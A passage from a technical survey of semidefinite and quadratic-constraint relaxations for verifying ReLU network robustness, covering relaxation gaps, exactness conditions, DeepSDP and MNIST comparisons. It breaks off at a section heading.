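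The remaining error of 0.414 comes from a mixture of two equally likely states, with inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. In the first state, the relaxed hidden values are 1.707 and 0.707, while the real ones are 2 and 0. In the second state, the two neurons swap values. Each neuron violates the ReLU equation by $-0.5$ in one state and $+0.5$ in the other, so its average violation is zero.

### A gap that grows with the dimension

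Raghunathan and colleagues extended this example to random networks with $d$ inputs in $[-1,1]$ and $m$ neurons. Each weight is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the goal is to maximise the sum of all the hidden values. They proved that the linear bound is at least $\tfrac12md$, while the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$, with probability at least $1-e^{-(m+d)}$.

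For the linear bound, every neuron's input ranges over $[-d,d]$, so at $x=0$ the triangle relaxation allows each of the $m$ hidden values to be $d/2$, for a total of $md/2$.

The semidefinite half limits the total squared length of the hidden vectors, $T=\mathrm{tr}\,P[zz^\top]$, where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries:

$$T=\mathrm{tr}\big(W P[xz^\top]\big)\le\lVert W\rVert_2\,\lVert P[xz^\top]\rVert_*\le\lVert W\rVert_2\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,P[xx^\top]}\,\sqrt T\le\lVert W\rVert_2\sqrt d\,\sqrt T .$$

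The equality is the ReLU equation, summed over neurons. Hölder's inequality gives the next step. In it, $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Positive semidefiniteness gives the step after that, and the last one holds because each of the $d$ inputs has $P[x_j^2]\le1$. Dividing by $\sqrt T$ leaves $\sqrt T\le\lVert W\rVert_2\sqrt d$. Positive semidefiniteness also gives $P[z_i]^2\le P[z_i^2]$, so for any output weights $c$

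$$c^\top P[z]\le\lVert c\rVert_2\sqrt T\le\sqrt d\,\lVert W\rVert_2\lVert c\rVert_2 .$$

Here $\lVert c\rVert_2=\sqrt m$, and a random sign matrix has $\lVert W\rVert_2$ of order $\sqrt m+\sqrt d$, which gives the stated result. The proof does not use the constraints $z\ge0$ or $z\ge Wx$.

For $m=d=100$, $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is about 20 and the lemma gives about 2,000, while the linear bound is at least 5,000. The argument from the two-neuron case gives a sharper comparison, in which the semidefinite bound is at most $\tfrac12\lVert W^\top\mathbf 1\rVert_1+\tfrac12\sqrt{md}\,\lVert W\rVert_2$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, and the linear bound equals $\tfrac12\lVert W^\top\mathbf 1\rVert_1+\tfrac12md$. With typical values these are about 1,400 and 5,400. The true maximum is at least $\lVert W^\top\mathbf 1\rVert_1\approx800$, because we can give each input the same sign as its column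 sum.

The guaranteed ratio between the bounds grows roughly like the smaller of $\sqrt m$ and $\sqrt d$, so the guaranteed improvement is small for a layer with few neurons or few inputs. The construction also makes every neuron unstable, with an interval centred on zero, which is the worst case for the triangle relaxation. Training can move a network away from this case.

### The 2018 comparison on MNIST

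Raghunathan and colleagues tested three MNIST networks, two with one hidden layer and one with three, on the same 1,000 test images at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. None of the networks was trained with the new relaxation. The table gives the share of images each method failed to certify and the share on which the PGD attack succeeded.

| Training method | PGD attack succeeds | Semidefinite | Linear | Gradient bound |
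|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Linear relaxation | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| PGD attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The gradient bound is the authors' earlier certificate, which bounds how fast the output can change anywhere in the input space. The gradient and linear bounds each worked only on the network trained for that bound. The semidefinite bound worked on all three networks, and it was slightly better than the linear bound even on the network trained to make the linear bound tight.

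The 100% in the last row overstates the weakness of the triangles, because both relaxations used crude intermediate bounds from plain interval arithmetic for the deep network. When Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, reran the linear program with tighter intermediate bounds, it verified 65 of the first 100 test images. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, report that a linear program left 78% of all 10,000 test images uncertified. Much of the linear program's failure in 2018 therefore came from the crude bounds, although the semidefinite program certified 82% of images with them.

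A second discrepancy appears on the network trained with the gradient penalty, where Batten and colleagues' linear program verified 35% of images, compared with 3% in 2018. Better intermediate bounds can't explain it, because the network has one hidden layer, for which interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds. The different test samples may explain part of the gap, but 32 points seems too large for them to explain all of it.

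The semidefinite program also relies on intermediate bounds, and without them it failed on more than 90% of examples. This result must come from the deep network, because a network with one hidden layer has no hidden-layer bounds to remove. Without the bounds, coupling the deep network's neurons through one matrix was not enough.

### Exactness over one hidden layer

Zhang asked when the relaxation has no gap. The test is whether every vector in the solution is a multiple of $\vec e$, or equivalently whether the lifted matrix has rank one. Only the input vectors need checking, because this property passes from layer to layer. If a neuron's input vector is $\alpha\vec e$ with $\alpha\ge0$, the ReLU constraints give $\lVert\vec z\rVert^2\le\alpha\,\vec e\cdot\vec z\le(\vec e\cdot\vec z)^2$, so $\vec z$ is no longer than its component along $\vec e$ and must be a multiple of $\vec e$. If $\alpha<0$,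 the constraints force $\vec z=0$. In the two-neuron solution above, $\vec x_2$ is perpendicular to $\vec e$, so the test fails.

Zhang requires the rank-one solution to be unique, which is a stronger condition than a zero relaxation gap. Interior-point solvers converge to a solution of the highest rank available, so they wouldn't find a rank-one solution if higher-rank solutions also existed.

The theorem concerns a modified problem. Given an input $\bar x$, it asks for the smallest Euclidean change that brings the hidden layer's output within distance $r$ of a target $\hat z$:

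$$\min_x\;\lVert x-\bar x\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)-\hat z\rVert_2\le r .$$

In Zhang's application, the ball around $\hat z$ lies inside the region where the classifier misclassifies the input. An exact solution is then a real attack, and its distance from the original input is an upper limit on the smallest successful change, whereas a robustness certificate requires a lower limit.

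For one neuron with $\hat z>r>0$, the geometry is simple. For a fixed $\vec x$, the permitted $\vec z$ fill a ball with centre $\tfrac12\vec x$ and radius $\tfrac12\lVert\vec x\rVert$, cut off by a plane. The ball comes within $r$ of $\hat z\vec e$ when

$$\lVert 2\hat z\,\vec e-\vec x\rVert-\lVert\vec x\rVert\le 2r .$$

The boundary of this region is a hyperbola with foci at the origin and $2\hat z\vec e$. The relaxation projects $\bar x\vec e$ onto the region behind it. If the nearest point is the tip, $(\hat z-r)\vec e$, the solution is collinear and the relaxation is exact. Zhang proved that this happens when $\hat z-\bar x<\hat z^2/r$. When $\bar x$ is farther from the tip, the nearest point is on the side of the hyperbola and the relaxation is not exact.

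For $\hat z=1$, $\bar x=-1$ and $r=0.25$, the condition is $2<4$, which holds, and the relaxation returns the true distance, 1.75. With $r=0.8$, the condition is $2<1.25$, which fails. The true distance is then 1.2, because the input has to rise to 0.2, but the relaxation returns 1.039 at $\vec x=(-0.28,\,0.749)$.

For a whole layer, the relaxation is exact if $\bar x$ already meets the target, or if

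$$r<\frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert W\bar x-\hat z\rVert_\infty<\frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2r\kappa},\qquad\kappa=\lVert W\rVert_2^2\,\lVert(WW^\top)^{-1}\rVert_\infty ,$$

where $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest target value, the norm of $W\bar x-\hat z$ is its largest absolute entry, and the norm of the inverse is its largest absolute row sum. The two-neuron network has $\kappa=1$. With $\bar x=(0,0)$, target $(1,1)$ and $r=0.2$, both conditions hold, and the relaxation finds the true distance of about 0.859. The same network has a gap of 0.414 when the task is to maximise its output.

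The assumptions are restrictive, though Zhang calls them mild. Every target value must be positive, so every neuron must be active at the target. The matrix $WW^\top$ must be invertible, so the layer can't have more neurons than inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Zhang's fully connected networks, which have 50 neurons that take 49 pixels as input. In 1,000 tests on the first layer of a convolutional network, the solver still found a rank-one solution every time, which suggests that exactness is more common than the theorem guarantees.

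Other exact cases also have a single layer. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves that its semidefinite bound is exact when ReLUs are applied directly to the points of an ℓ2 ball centred at zero. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* uses collinearity to find exact cases for DeepSDP, a related semidefinite program.

### What a second layer changes

On the same convolutional network, Zhang found no rank-one solution for two or more layers. The local search used in that experiment can miss such a solution, although in Zhang's experience it found one whenever the relaxation was exact.

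A network that applies ReLU twice to one number shows the cause. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the second layer changes nothing in the real problem. In the relaxation, suppose that $\bar x<0$ and that the first hidden vector $\vec z$ makes an angle $\theta$ with $\vec e$. The nearest permitted $\vec x$ is then at distance

$$\lVert\vec z\rVert+|\bar x|\cos\theta$$

from $\bar x\vec e$. Tilting $\vec z$ away from $\vec e$ lowers the second term and lengthens $\vec z$. With one layer, $\vec z$ must lie in a ball around $\hat z\vec e$, so its length grows quickly as it tilts. With two layers, $\vec z$ only has to satisfy the hyperbola condition, and its length grows much more slowly.

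The relaxation is exact for inputs in the range $|\bar x|<\hat z(\hat z-r)/r$ with one layer and $|\bar x|<\hat z(\hat z-r)/(\hat z+r)$ with two. With $\hat z=1$ and $r=0.25$, the limit drops from 3 to 0.6. At $\bar x=-1$, the true distance is 1.75 in both networks, but the relaxed distance is 1.75 with one layer and 1.687 with two.

Zhang's programs contain no intermediate bounds, which the deep MNIST network needed for useful certificates, so these failures don't show how loose the full program is. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* argues that the semidefinite relaxation's advantage over linear ones grows with depth, because one matrix couples all the layers. In Batten and colleagues' tests on networks with 100 neurons per layer, however, the gap in verified accuracy was smaller at nine layers than at six. At six layers, their program, which combines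 both relaxations, verified 75% of images and the linear program verified 21%. At nine layers, the figures were 35% and 18%.

### Exact bounds on the margin

Dvijotham and colleagues found a condition for the ordinary verification problem, in which the input set is a fixed ℓ∞ ball of radius $\rho$ and the objective is $c^\top z$. Written as a maximisation, it starts from a locally best input $x^\star$ at which no neuron's input is zero. Let $g$ be the gradient of the objective there, and let $s_i$ be the distance of neuron $i$'s input from zero. For one hidden layer, $x^\star$ is globally best and the relaxation is exact if

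$$\mathrm{diag}\!\Big(\frac{|g|}{\rho}\Big)-W^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\!\Big(\frac{\max(c,0)}{2s}\Big)W\;\succeq\;0 .$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}$ turns a vector into a diagonal matrix. Large gradients, inputs far from where a ReLU switches on or off, and a small radius help make the semidefinite bound exact. Only positive entries of $c$ work against exactness, because they add convex ReLU terms to the objective being maximized.

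The condition can hold while neurons are unstable. Let $x_1$ range over $[0,2]$ and $x_2$ over $[-1,1]$, and maximise $2z_1+z_2$ in the two-neuron network. Both neurons' inputs range over $[-1,3]$. The best input is $(2,1)$, where the output is 7, $g=(3,1)$ and $s=(3,1)$. The matrix in the condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix}13/6&1/6\\1/6&1/6\end{pmatrix},$$

which is positive semidefinite, so the semidefinite bound is exactly 7. The triangle relaxation gives 7.5.

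The condition fails for the original objective, $z_1+z_2$. At the best input $(1,0)$, the output is $2x_1$ and its gradient in $x_2$ is zero, so changing $x_2$ does not lower the output, and the relaxation can mix $x_2=1$ with $x_2=-1$.

Dvijotham and colleagues extended the condition to several hidden layers, so the relaxation can be exact for deep networks if every layer satisfies a similar inequality. They argue that adversarially trained networks are likely to have the required local linearity, because earlier work found that such training makes networks more linear near the given inputs. The margins and gradients must also be large relative to the radius.

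### When neither relaxation dominates

Moving the input box of the two-neuron network can change which bound is tighter. Let $x_1$ range over $[h-1,h+1]$ with $0\le h\le2$, keep $x_2$ in $[-1,1]$, and maximise $z_1+z_2$ again. The true maximum is $2(h+1)$. The triangle bound is $\tfrac32(h+2)$, and the semidefinite bound, by the parallelogram argument, is $h+1+\sqrt{(h+1)^2+1}$.

| $h$ | Range of each neuron's input | True maximum | Triangle | Semidefinite |
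|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−2, 2] | 2 | 3 | 2.414 |
| 1 | [−1, 3] | 4 | 4.5 | 4.236 |
| 1.8 | [−0.2, 3.8] | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.773 |
| 2 | [0, 4] | 6 | 6 | 6.162 |

The bounds cross at $h=\sqrt{8/3}\approx1.63$. Beyond that point the neurons are almost always active, so the triangles become very thin. The semidefinite relaxation keeps some slack because $\vec x_2$ can still point away from $\vec e$. Replacing stable neurons by linear equations fixes the last row of the table but not the row above it, where both neurons are still slightly unstable.

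Batten and colleagues saw this reversal on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and no adversarial training. The 2018 semidefinite program verified fewer images than the linear program at radii 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, and took longer. They attribute the reversal to the slack on stable neurons. Adding the triangle's upper edge to the semidefinite program gives a bound at least as good as either relaxation alone.

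The 2018 networks fit the same pattern. The semidefinite program certified 77 percentage points more images than the linear one on the network where most neurons were unstable, and only 2 points more on the network where most were stable.

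## Quadratic constraints and the S-procedure from robust control

The Shor relaxation looks for the worst mixture of network states, and its dual provides a proof. Control engineers start from the dual. Robust control studies feedback systems in which some part is nonlinear, varies over time or is hard to model exactly. Engineers describe that part with quadratic inequalities that all its input-output pairs satisfy, then prove the property they want by adding these inequalities with suitable weights. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) applied this method to neural networks and named the resulting semidefinite program DeepSDP.

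### The S-procedure on one ReLU

Suppose that the quadratic functions $q_1,\dots,q_m$ are non-negative at every point a system can reach, and that we want to prove the same for $q_0$. The S-procedure looks for weights $\tau_j\ge0$ such that

$$q_0(v)-\sum_j\tau_j\,q_j(v)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every } v .$$

At a reachable point the weighted sum is non-negative, so $q_0$ is too. The condition must also hold at points that the system can't reach. This makes it easy to check, because a quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite. That matrix depends linearly on the weights, so a semidefinite solver can search for them. Control engineers call such a condition a linear matrix inequality.

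Take a single neuron $z=\max(0,x)$ with $x$ in $[-1,3]$. The largest value of $z-\tfrac34x$ is 0.75. The following equation holds for all real $x$ and $z$:

$$\tfrac78+\tfrac34x-z\;=\;\tfrac18(x+1)(3-x)+\tfrac12\,z(x-z)+\tfrac12\big(1+\tfrac12x-z\big)^2 .$$

When $z$ is the neuron's output, the first term on the right is non-negative because $x$ lies in its interval, the second is zero by the ReLU equation, and the third is a square. The weights $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac12$ are therefore enough to prove that $z-\tfrac34x\le0.875$, which is also the bound that the Shor relaxation gives.

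### When the S-procedure loses something

The proof above misses the true maximum by 0.125, and no other weights on the same constraints do better. With a single constraint, this cannot happen. A theorem called the S-lemma, which goes back to the control theorist Vladimir Yakubovich, covers the case of one inequality $q_1\ge0$ that holds strictly at some point. If $q_0\ge0$ wherever $q_1\ge0$, then a suitable weight always exists. The worst case of a linear function over an ℓ2 ball is an example. With $\delta=x-\bar x$ and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho$,

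$$\rho\lVert c\rVert_2-c^\top\delta=\frac{\lVert c\rVert_2}{2\rho}\big(\rho^2-\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\big)+\frac{\lVert c\rVert_2}{2\rho}\Big\lVert\delta-\frac{\rho\,c}{\lVert c\rVert_2}\Big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

so one weight proves the exact bound $c^\top\delta\le\rho\lVert c\rVert_2$.

Describing a ReLU over an interval takes several constraints, so the S-lemma no longer applies. How loose the bound is then depends on which valid inequalities we include. If we add the triangle relaxation's upper edge, $\tfrac34(x+1)-z\ge0$, with weight 1, the bound for this neuron drops to 0.75, which is exact.

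### Inequalities for sets and activations

DeepSDP lets the solver choose the weights on the constraints, so it needs a family of valid inequalities for each component. In these inequalities, $a$ is a neuron's input, $z$ is its output, and $\Delta$ is the difference between two evaluations of the same activation function.

| Component | Valid inequalities | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Box $l\le x\le u$ | $(x_i-l_i)(u_i-x_i)\ge0$ | one per input |
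| Polytope $Hx\le h$ | $(h_i-H_ix)(h_j-H_jx)\ge0$ | one per pair of faces |
| Ellipsoid $\lVert Ax+b\rVert_2\le1$ | $1-\lVert Ax+b\rVert_2^2\ge0$ | one |
| Activation with slope in $[\alpha,\beta]$ | $(\Delta z-\alpha\Delta a)(\beta\Delta a-\Delta z)\ge0$ | one per pair of evaluations |
| ReLU | $z(a-z)=0,\; z\ge0,\; z\ge a$ | three per neuron |

Points in a box also satisfy products of constraints on different inputs, such as $(x_1-l_1)(u_2-x_2)\ge0$. Fazlyab and colleagues found that adding these products did not tighten the bounds in their tests. Adding them doesn't tighten the bound for the two-neuron network either, because the relaxed solution with output 2.414 already satisfies all of them.

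The slope inequality extends the method beyond ReLU. A line through any two points on the graph of tanh or the sigmoid has a slope between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds $\tfrac14$, so the range $[0,\tfrac14]$ is also valid and is tighter than the $[0,1]$ that Fazlyab and colleagues list. Bounds on a neuron's input tighten the constraints further. For inputs in $[-1,2]$, for example, $\tanh(a)$ always lies between $0.482a$ and $a$. Applying the slope inequality to two runs of the same network on different inputs also gives a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change.

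For ReLU, the slope inequality alone is too weak. Comparing a neuron with its value at zero gives $z(a-z)\ge0$, and for a positive $a$ this allows every $z$ between 0 and $a$. The graph of ReLU lies on the boundary of that region, so DeepSDP uses the three exact ReLU conditions instead. Other exact descriptions exist. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* gives one with an extra switch variable $s$ for each neuron:

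$$s(s-1)=0,\qquad (s-\tfrac12)\,a\ge0,\qquad z=sa .$$

Before solving, Fazlyab and colleagues use interval arithmetic to find neurons that are always active or always inactive. For an always-active neuron, they replace the ReLU equation with $(z-a)^2=0$ and add the linear equation $z=a$, which removes the slack that the plain relaxation leaves. In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that a linear equation holds in every state of the relaxed mixture exactly when both the equation and its square hold on average.

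### One matrix inequality for the whole network

The desired property is also a quadratic inequality. To prove that $c^\top f(x)\le d$, DeepSDP uses a matrix $S$ for which

$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\f(x)\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} S\begin{pmatrix}x\\f(x)\\1\end{pmatrix}=2\big(c^\top f(x)-d\big).$$

The matrix may also contain terms in the input $x$, which matters for feedback loops. Let $P$ be a weighted sum of the inequalities for the input set and $Q$ a weighted sum of those for the activations. Each matrix acts on its own list of variables, so DeepSDP first rewrites all three in terms of one vector that holds the input, every hidden value and the constant 1. It does this by multiplying with matrices built from the weights and biases. The condition is then

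$$M_{\mathrm{in}}(P)+M_{\mathrm{mid}}(Q)+M_{\mathrm{out}}(S)\;\preceq\;0 ,$$

where $\preceq0$ means that the negative of the matrix is positive semidefinite. If we multiply by the vector of a real run from both sides, the first two terms are non-negative, so the third cannot be positive, and the property holds.

For the single neuron, with the vector $(x,z,1)$ and the weights $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac12$, the three matrices add up to

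$$\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac18&0&\tfrac18\\0&0&0\\\tfrac18&0&\tfrac38\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac14&0\\\tfrac14&-\tfrac12&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-\tfrac38\\0&0&\tfrac12\\-\tfrac38&\tfrac12&-\tfrac78\end{pmatrix}=-\tfrac12\,pp^\top,\qquad p=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\-1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand side is minus the square in the earlier equation, so the condition holds.

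The same approach works for deeper networks. If all neurons use the same activation function, we can stack the layers into one long vector and treat the network as a single large layer. The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, plus one for the constant, so it is as large as the lifted matrix in the Shor relaxation.

### The dual of the Shor relaxation

Write the Shor relaxation of a maximisation problem with a matrix $C$ for the objective and a matrix $A_j$ for each constraint:

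$$\max_P\;\langle C,P\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle A_j,P\rangle\ge0,\quad P[1]=1,\quad P\succeq0 .$$

An equation counts as two opposite inequalities. With $E$ for the matrix whose only non-zero entry is the 1 in its top left corner, the dual is

$$\min_{d,\tau}\;d\quad\text{subject to}\quad R=d\,E-C-\sum_j\tau_jA_j\succeq0,\quad\tau_j\ge0 .$$

Multiplying $R$ by a vector $v$ that starts with 1 from both sides gives

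$$d-v^\top Cv=\sum_j\tau_j\,v^\top A_jv+v^\top Rv ,$$

which is an S-procedure proof that the objective never exceeds $d$. By weak duality, $d\ge\langle C,P\rangle$ also holds for every relaxed matrix $P$, so the S-procedure can never give a better bound than the Shor relaxation with the same constraints.

The two-neuron network shows the two programs closing in on the same number. For any $\lambda>0$,

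$$\begin{aligned}
1+\lambda+\tfrac1{2\lambda}-z_1-z_2\;=\;&\tfrac{1+\lambda}2(1-x_1^2)+\tfrac\lambda2(1-x_2^2)\\
&+\lambda z_1(x_1+x_2-z_1)+\lambda z_2(x_1-x_2-z_2)\\
&+\tfrac12(1-x_1)^2+\lambda\big(z_1-\tfrac{x_1+x_2}2-\tfrac1{2\lambda}\big)^2+\lambda\big(z_2-\tfrac{x_1-x_2}2-\tfrac1{2\lambda}\big)^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

Every term on the right is nonnegative on the real network, so the output is at most $1+\lambda+\tfrac1{2\lambda}$. With $\lambda=1$ the bound is 2.5. The best choice, $\lambda=1/\sqrt2$, gives $1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$, which is the optimum of the Shor relaxation.

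The two optima agree whenever strong duality holds. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* uses a sufficient condition for strong duality that suits DeepSDP, namely that both programs have optimal solutions and the dual's optimal solutions form a bounded set. Under strong duality, DeepSDP is exact if and only if the Shor relaxation with the same constraints is exact.

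### Constraints between pairs of neurons

DeepSDP and the 2018 relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues differ in their constraints as well as in the side from which they approach the problem. Since every neuron applies the same function, the slope inequality also holds between two different neurons $i$ and $j$:

$$(z_i-z_j)\big((z_i-z_j)-(a_i-a_j)\big)\le0 .$$

In the vector picture, this forces neurons with equal input vectors to have equal output vectors, which the single-neuron constraints don't require. Take $z=\max(0,x)$ and $y=\max(0,z)$ with $x$ in $[-1,1]$, and maximise $y-z$, which is always zero in the real network. With no bounds on $z$, the single-neuron constraints allow $\vec x=\vec z=(0,1)$ and $\vec y=(0.5,0.5)$, so the relaxed optimum is 0.5. Both neurons receive the same vector but have different outputs, so the pair constraint excludes this point and lowers the optimum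 to $2/(3\sqrt3)\approx0.385$. Adding the intermediate bound $0\le z\le1$ instead of the pair constraint lowers the optimum further, to 0.125.

Constraints on pairs of neurons within one layer seem to add little. The relaxed solution of the two-neuron network already strictly satisfies the pair constraint (the left side is $-1$), so the bound stays at 2.414. In experiments by Fazlyab and colleagues, leaving out the pairs within each layer did not loosen the bounds, while including pairs across layers tightened them, especially in deep networks.

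They also compared four methods on random ReLU networks with ten inputs, each ranging over $[0.8,1.2]$. The table shows the average upper bound on the output over 100 networks of each depth and the average solving time of the two semidefinite programs.

| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | 2018 semidefinite | Linear | DeepSDP time | 2018 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |
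| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8 s | 5 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34 s | 31 s |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79 s | 95 s |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 | 165 s | 208 s |

DeepSDP's bound is 8% lower than the 2018 relaxation's at two layers, which removes about a third of the gap to the true maximum, and 18% lower at five. The pair constraints may not explain all of this improvement, since DeepSDP is also more accurate for neurons that never switch, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Both semidefinite bounds still more than quadruple with each layer after the second. The true maximum only doubled from one layer to two, so much of that growth is probably slack, although there are no exact results for deeper networks to confirm this.

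The pairs add a lot of computation because their number grows with the square of the number of neurons. A network with 500 hidden neurons has 124,750 pairs, compared with 1,500 weights for the single-neuron constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that including all the pairs is infeasible even for medium-sized networks. They found most pairs redundant but had no rule for choosing the useful ones in advance. Leaving out pairs reduces the number of weights but not the size of the matrix. Sparse versions of DeepSDP reduce the matrix size.

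### Enclosing the set of possible outputs

Verifying a controller or a multi-output network often requires a region that contains all possible outputs, rather than a bound on one number. The simplest region is a polytope. The user picks directions $c_1,\dots,c_m$, and for each one the solver finds the smallest $d_i$ that it can certify as an upper bound on $c_i^\top f(x)$.

The smallest ellipsoid takes one larger program. DeepSDP describes the ellipsoid as $\lVert Ay+b\rVert_2\le1$ and minimises its volume by minimising $\log\det(A^{-1})$. Now $M_{\mathrm{out}}$ contains products of the unknowns $A$ and $b$, so the condition is no longer linear. The remedy is a standard one. Write $Fv$ for $Af(x)+b$, where the matrix $F$ is linear in $A$ and $b$, and $e$ for the unit vector that picks out the constant. The condition has the form $N+F^\top F\preceq0$ with $N=M_{\mathrm{in}}(P)+M_{\mathrm{mid}}(Q)-ee^\top$,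 and this is equivalent to

$$\begin{pmatrix}N&F^\top\\F&-I\end{pmatrix}\preceq0 ,$$

which is linear in all the unknowns.

An ellipsoid can be much looser than a polytope, even in one dimension. The neuron with inputs in $[-1,3]$ has outputs in $[0,3]$, and two half-spaces give exactly this interval. The best ellipsoid, using the interval constraint on $x$ and the three ReLU constraints, is $[-1,3]$. The certificate is

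$$4-(z-1)^2=(x+1)(3-x)+2(z-x)+2z(x-z)+(x-z)^2 .$$

An ellipsoid limits the average of $z^2$ in the relaxed mixture, whereas a half-space limits only the average of $z$. The mixture can have $P[z]=0$ and $P[z^2]=3$, so no smaller interval works for the ellipsoid.

### A neural controller in a feedback loop

Fazlyab and colleagues applied DeepSDP to a controller for a system with two state variables and one control input $u$:

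$$x_{t+1}=1.2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}x_t+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}u_t,\qquad \lVert x_t\rVert_\infty\le5,\quad|u_t|\le1 .$$

Without control, the state grows by at least 20% per step in the long run. The original controller used model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem over several future steps and applies the first action. To avoid solving this problem while the system runs, a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons was trained to imitate the controller, using 6,284 sampled states. The network doesn't automatically respect the limits on $x$ and $u$.

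They enforced the limit on $u$ by clipping the network's output to $[-1,1]$. Clipping is itself a two-layer ReLU network, because

$$\mathrm{clip}(f)=1-\max\big(0,\,2-\max(0,f+1)\big),$$

so DeepSDP covers it like any other layer. For the state, they looked for an invariant set, meaning a set that the system never leaves once inside. Their candidates were squares $\lVert x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$. DeepSDP encloses all the states that the system can reach from the square in one step, using one program per face of the enclosing polytope. If the polytope lies inside the square, the argument repeats at every later step, and the state stays in the square forever.

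The largest certified square has $\epsilon=0.65$. It covers only 1.7% of the area of permitted states, mostly because the region has to be a square. From the corner $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$, the first state variable moves to $2.4\epsilon+u$. Keeping it at or below $\epsilon$ requires $u\le-1.4\epsilon$, and since $u$ can't go below $-1$, no controller can keep a square with $\epsilon>0.714$ invariant. The certified half-width is within about 9% of this limit, so a much larger certified region would need a different shape.

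### When DeepSDP is exact

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* studies when the semidefinite relaxation is exact for networks with one hidden layer, where the goal is to enclose the outputs in a polytope. It contains three theorems and no numerical tests. The proofs use the same collinearity test as Zhang's, but with a fixed input set. They leave out the pair constraints, since adding them can't make an exact relaxation inexact.

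The theorem implies that DeepSDP is exact for a single neuron $z=\max(0,x+b)$ if the centre of the input interval is at least $-b$, the point where the neuron switches on. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For $b=0$ and inputs in $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, the relaxed upper limit on $z$ is $\tfrac12\big(x+\sqrt{(l+u)x-lu}\big)$. This function is concave in $x$, and its maximum is the true value $u$ whenever $l\ge-3u$. The bound is therefore exact on $[-3,1]$, even though the centre of that interval is $-1$, which is below the threshold of 0. On $[-5,1]$ the bound is 1.125, while the true maximum is 1.

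The theorem for boxes assumes that the weight matrix is the identity, so each neuron has its own input and the single-neuron result applies to each coordinate separately. The theorem does not cover networks in which neurons share inputs, such as the two-neuron network.

For ℓ2 balls, the paper claims that DeepSDP is exact with one hidden layer, whatever the weights. A small network is a counterexample. Let $w_1,w_2,w_3$ be unit vectors at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°, let $x$ range over the unit disc, and apply ReLU to the six numbers $\pm w_k^\top x$. The six outputs sum to $\sum_k|w_k^\top x|$, which has a maximum of 2 at $x=w_2$. In the relaxation, let $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ be perpendicular to each other and to $\vec e$, each with squared length $\tfrac12$, which the ball constraint allows. Every neuron then receives a vector of length $1/\sqrt2$ and can output half of that length, so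 the relaxed sum reaches $3/\sqrt2\approx2.121$. This point also satisfies all the pair constraints.

The proof writes the input vectors as combinations of $\vec e$ and the hidden vectors, with coefficients that depend on the hidden vectors. It then replaces the hidden vectors by their components along $\vec e$ but wrongly keeps the coefficients fixed. The coefficients would change, so the new input vectors need not satisfy the constraints. The result still holds in special cases, such as the zero-centred ball that *SDP-CROWN* covers.

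## Constraints that shrink the remaining gap

A constraint is valid if every real run of the network satisfies it. Adding a valid constraint leaves the exact problem unchanged, but it can tighten the relaxation by excluding points that no real run produces. The intermediate bounds are valid constraints.

The two-neuron network is a convenient test for other constraints because we know its relaxed optimum exactly. The vectors $\vec x_1=\vec e=(1,0)$, $\vec x_2=(0,1)$, $\vec z_1=(1.207,\,0.5)$ and $\vec z_2=(1.207,\,-0.5)$ attain the bound of $1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$. If they satisfy a new constraint, that constraint does not tighten the bound.

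Neuron $i$ has input $a_i$, and $r_i=z_i-a_i$ is the negative part of that input, which is 3 when $a_i=-3$ and 0 when $a_i$ is positive. Both $z_i$ and $r_i$ are nonnegative, and the ReLU equation is $z_ir_i=0$. At the relaxed optimum, $\vec r_1=(0.207,\,-0.5)$ and $\vec r_2=(0.207,\,0.5)$.

### The triangle's upper edge

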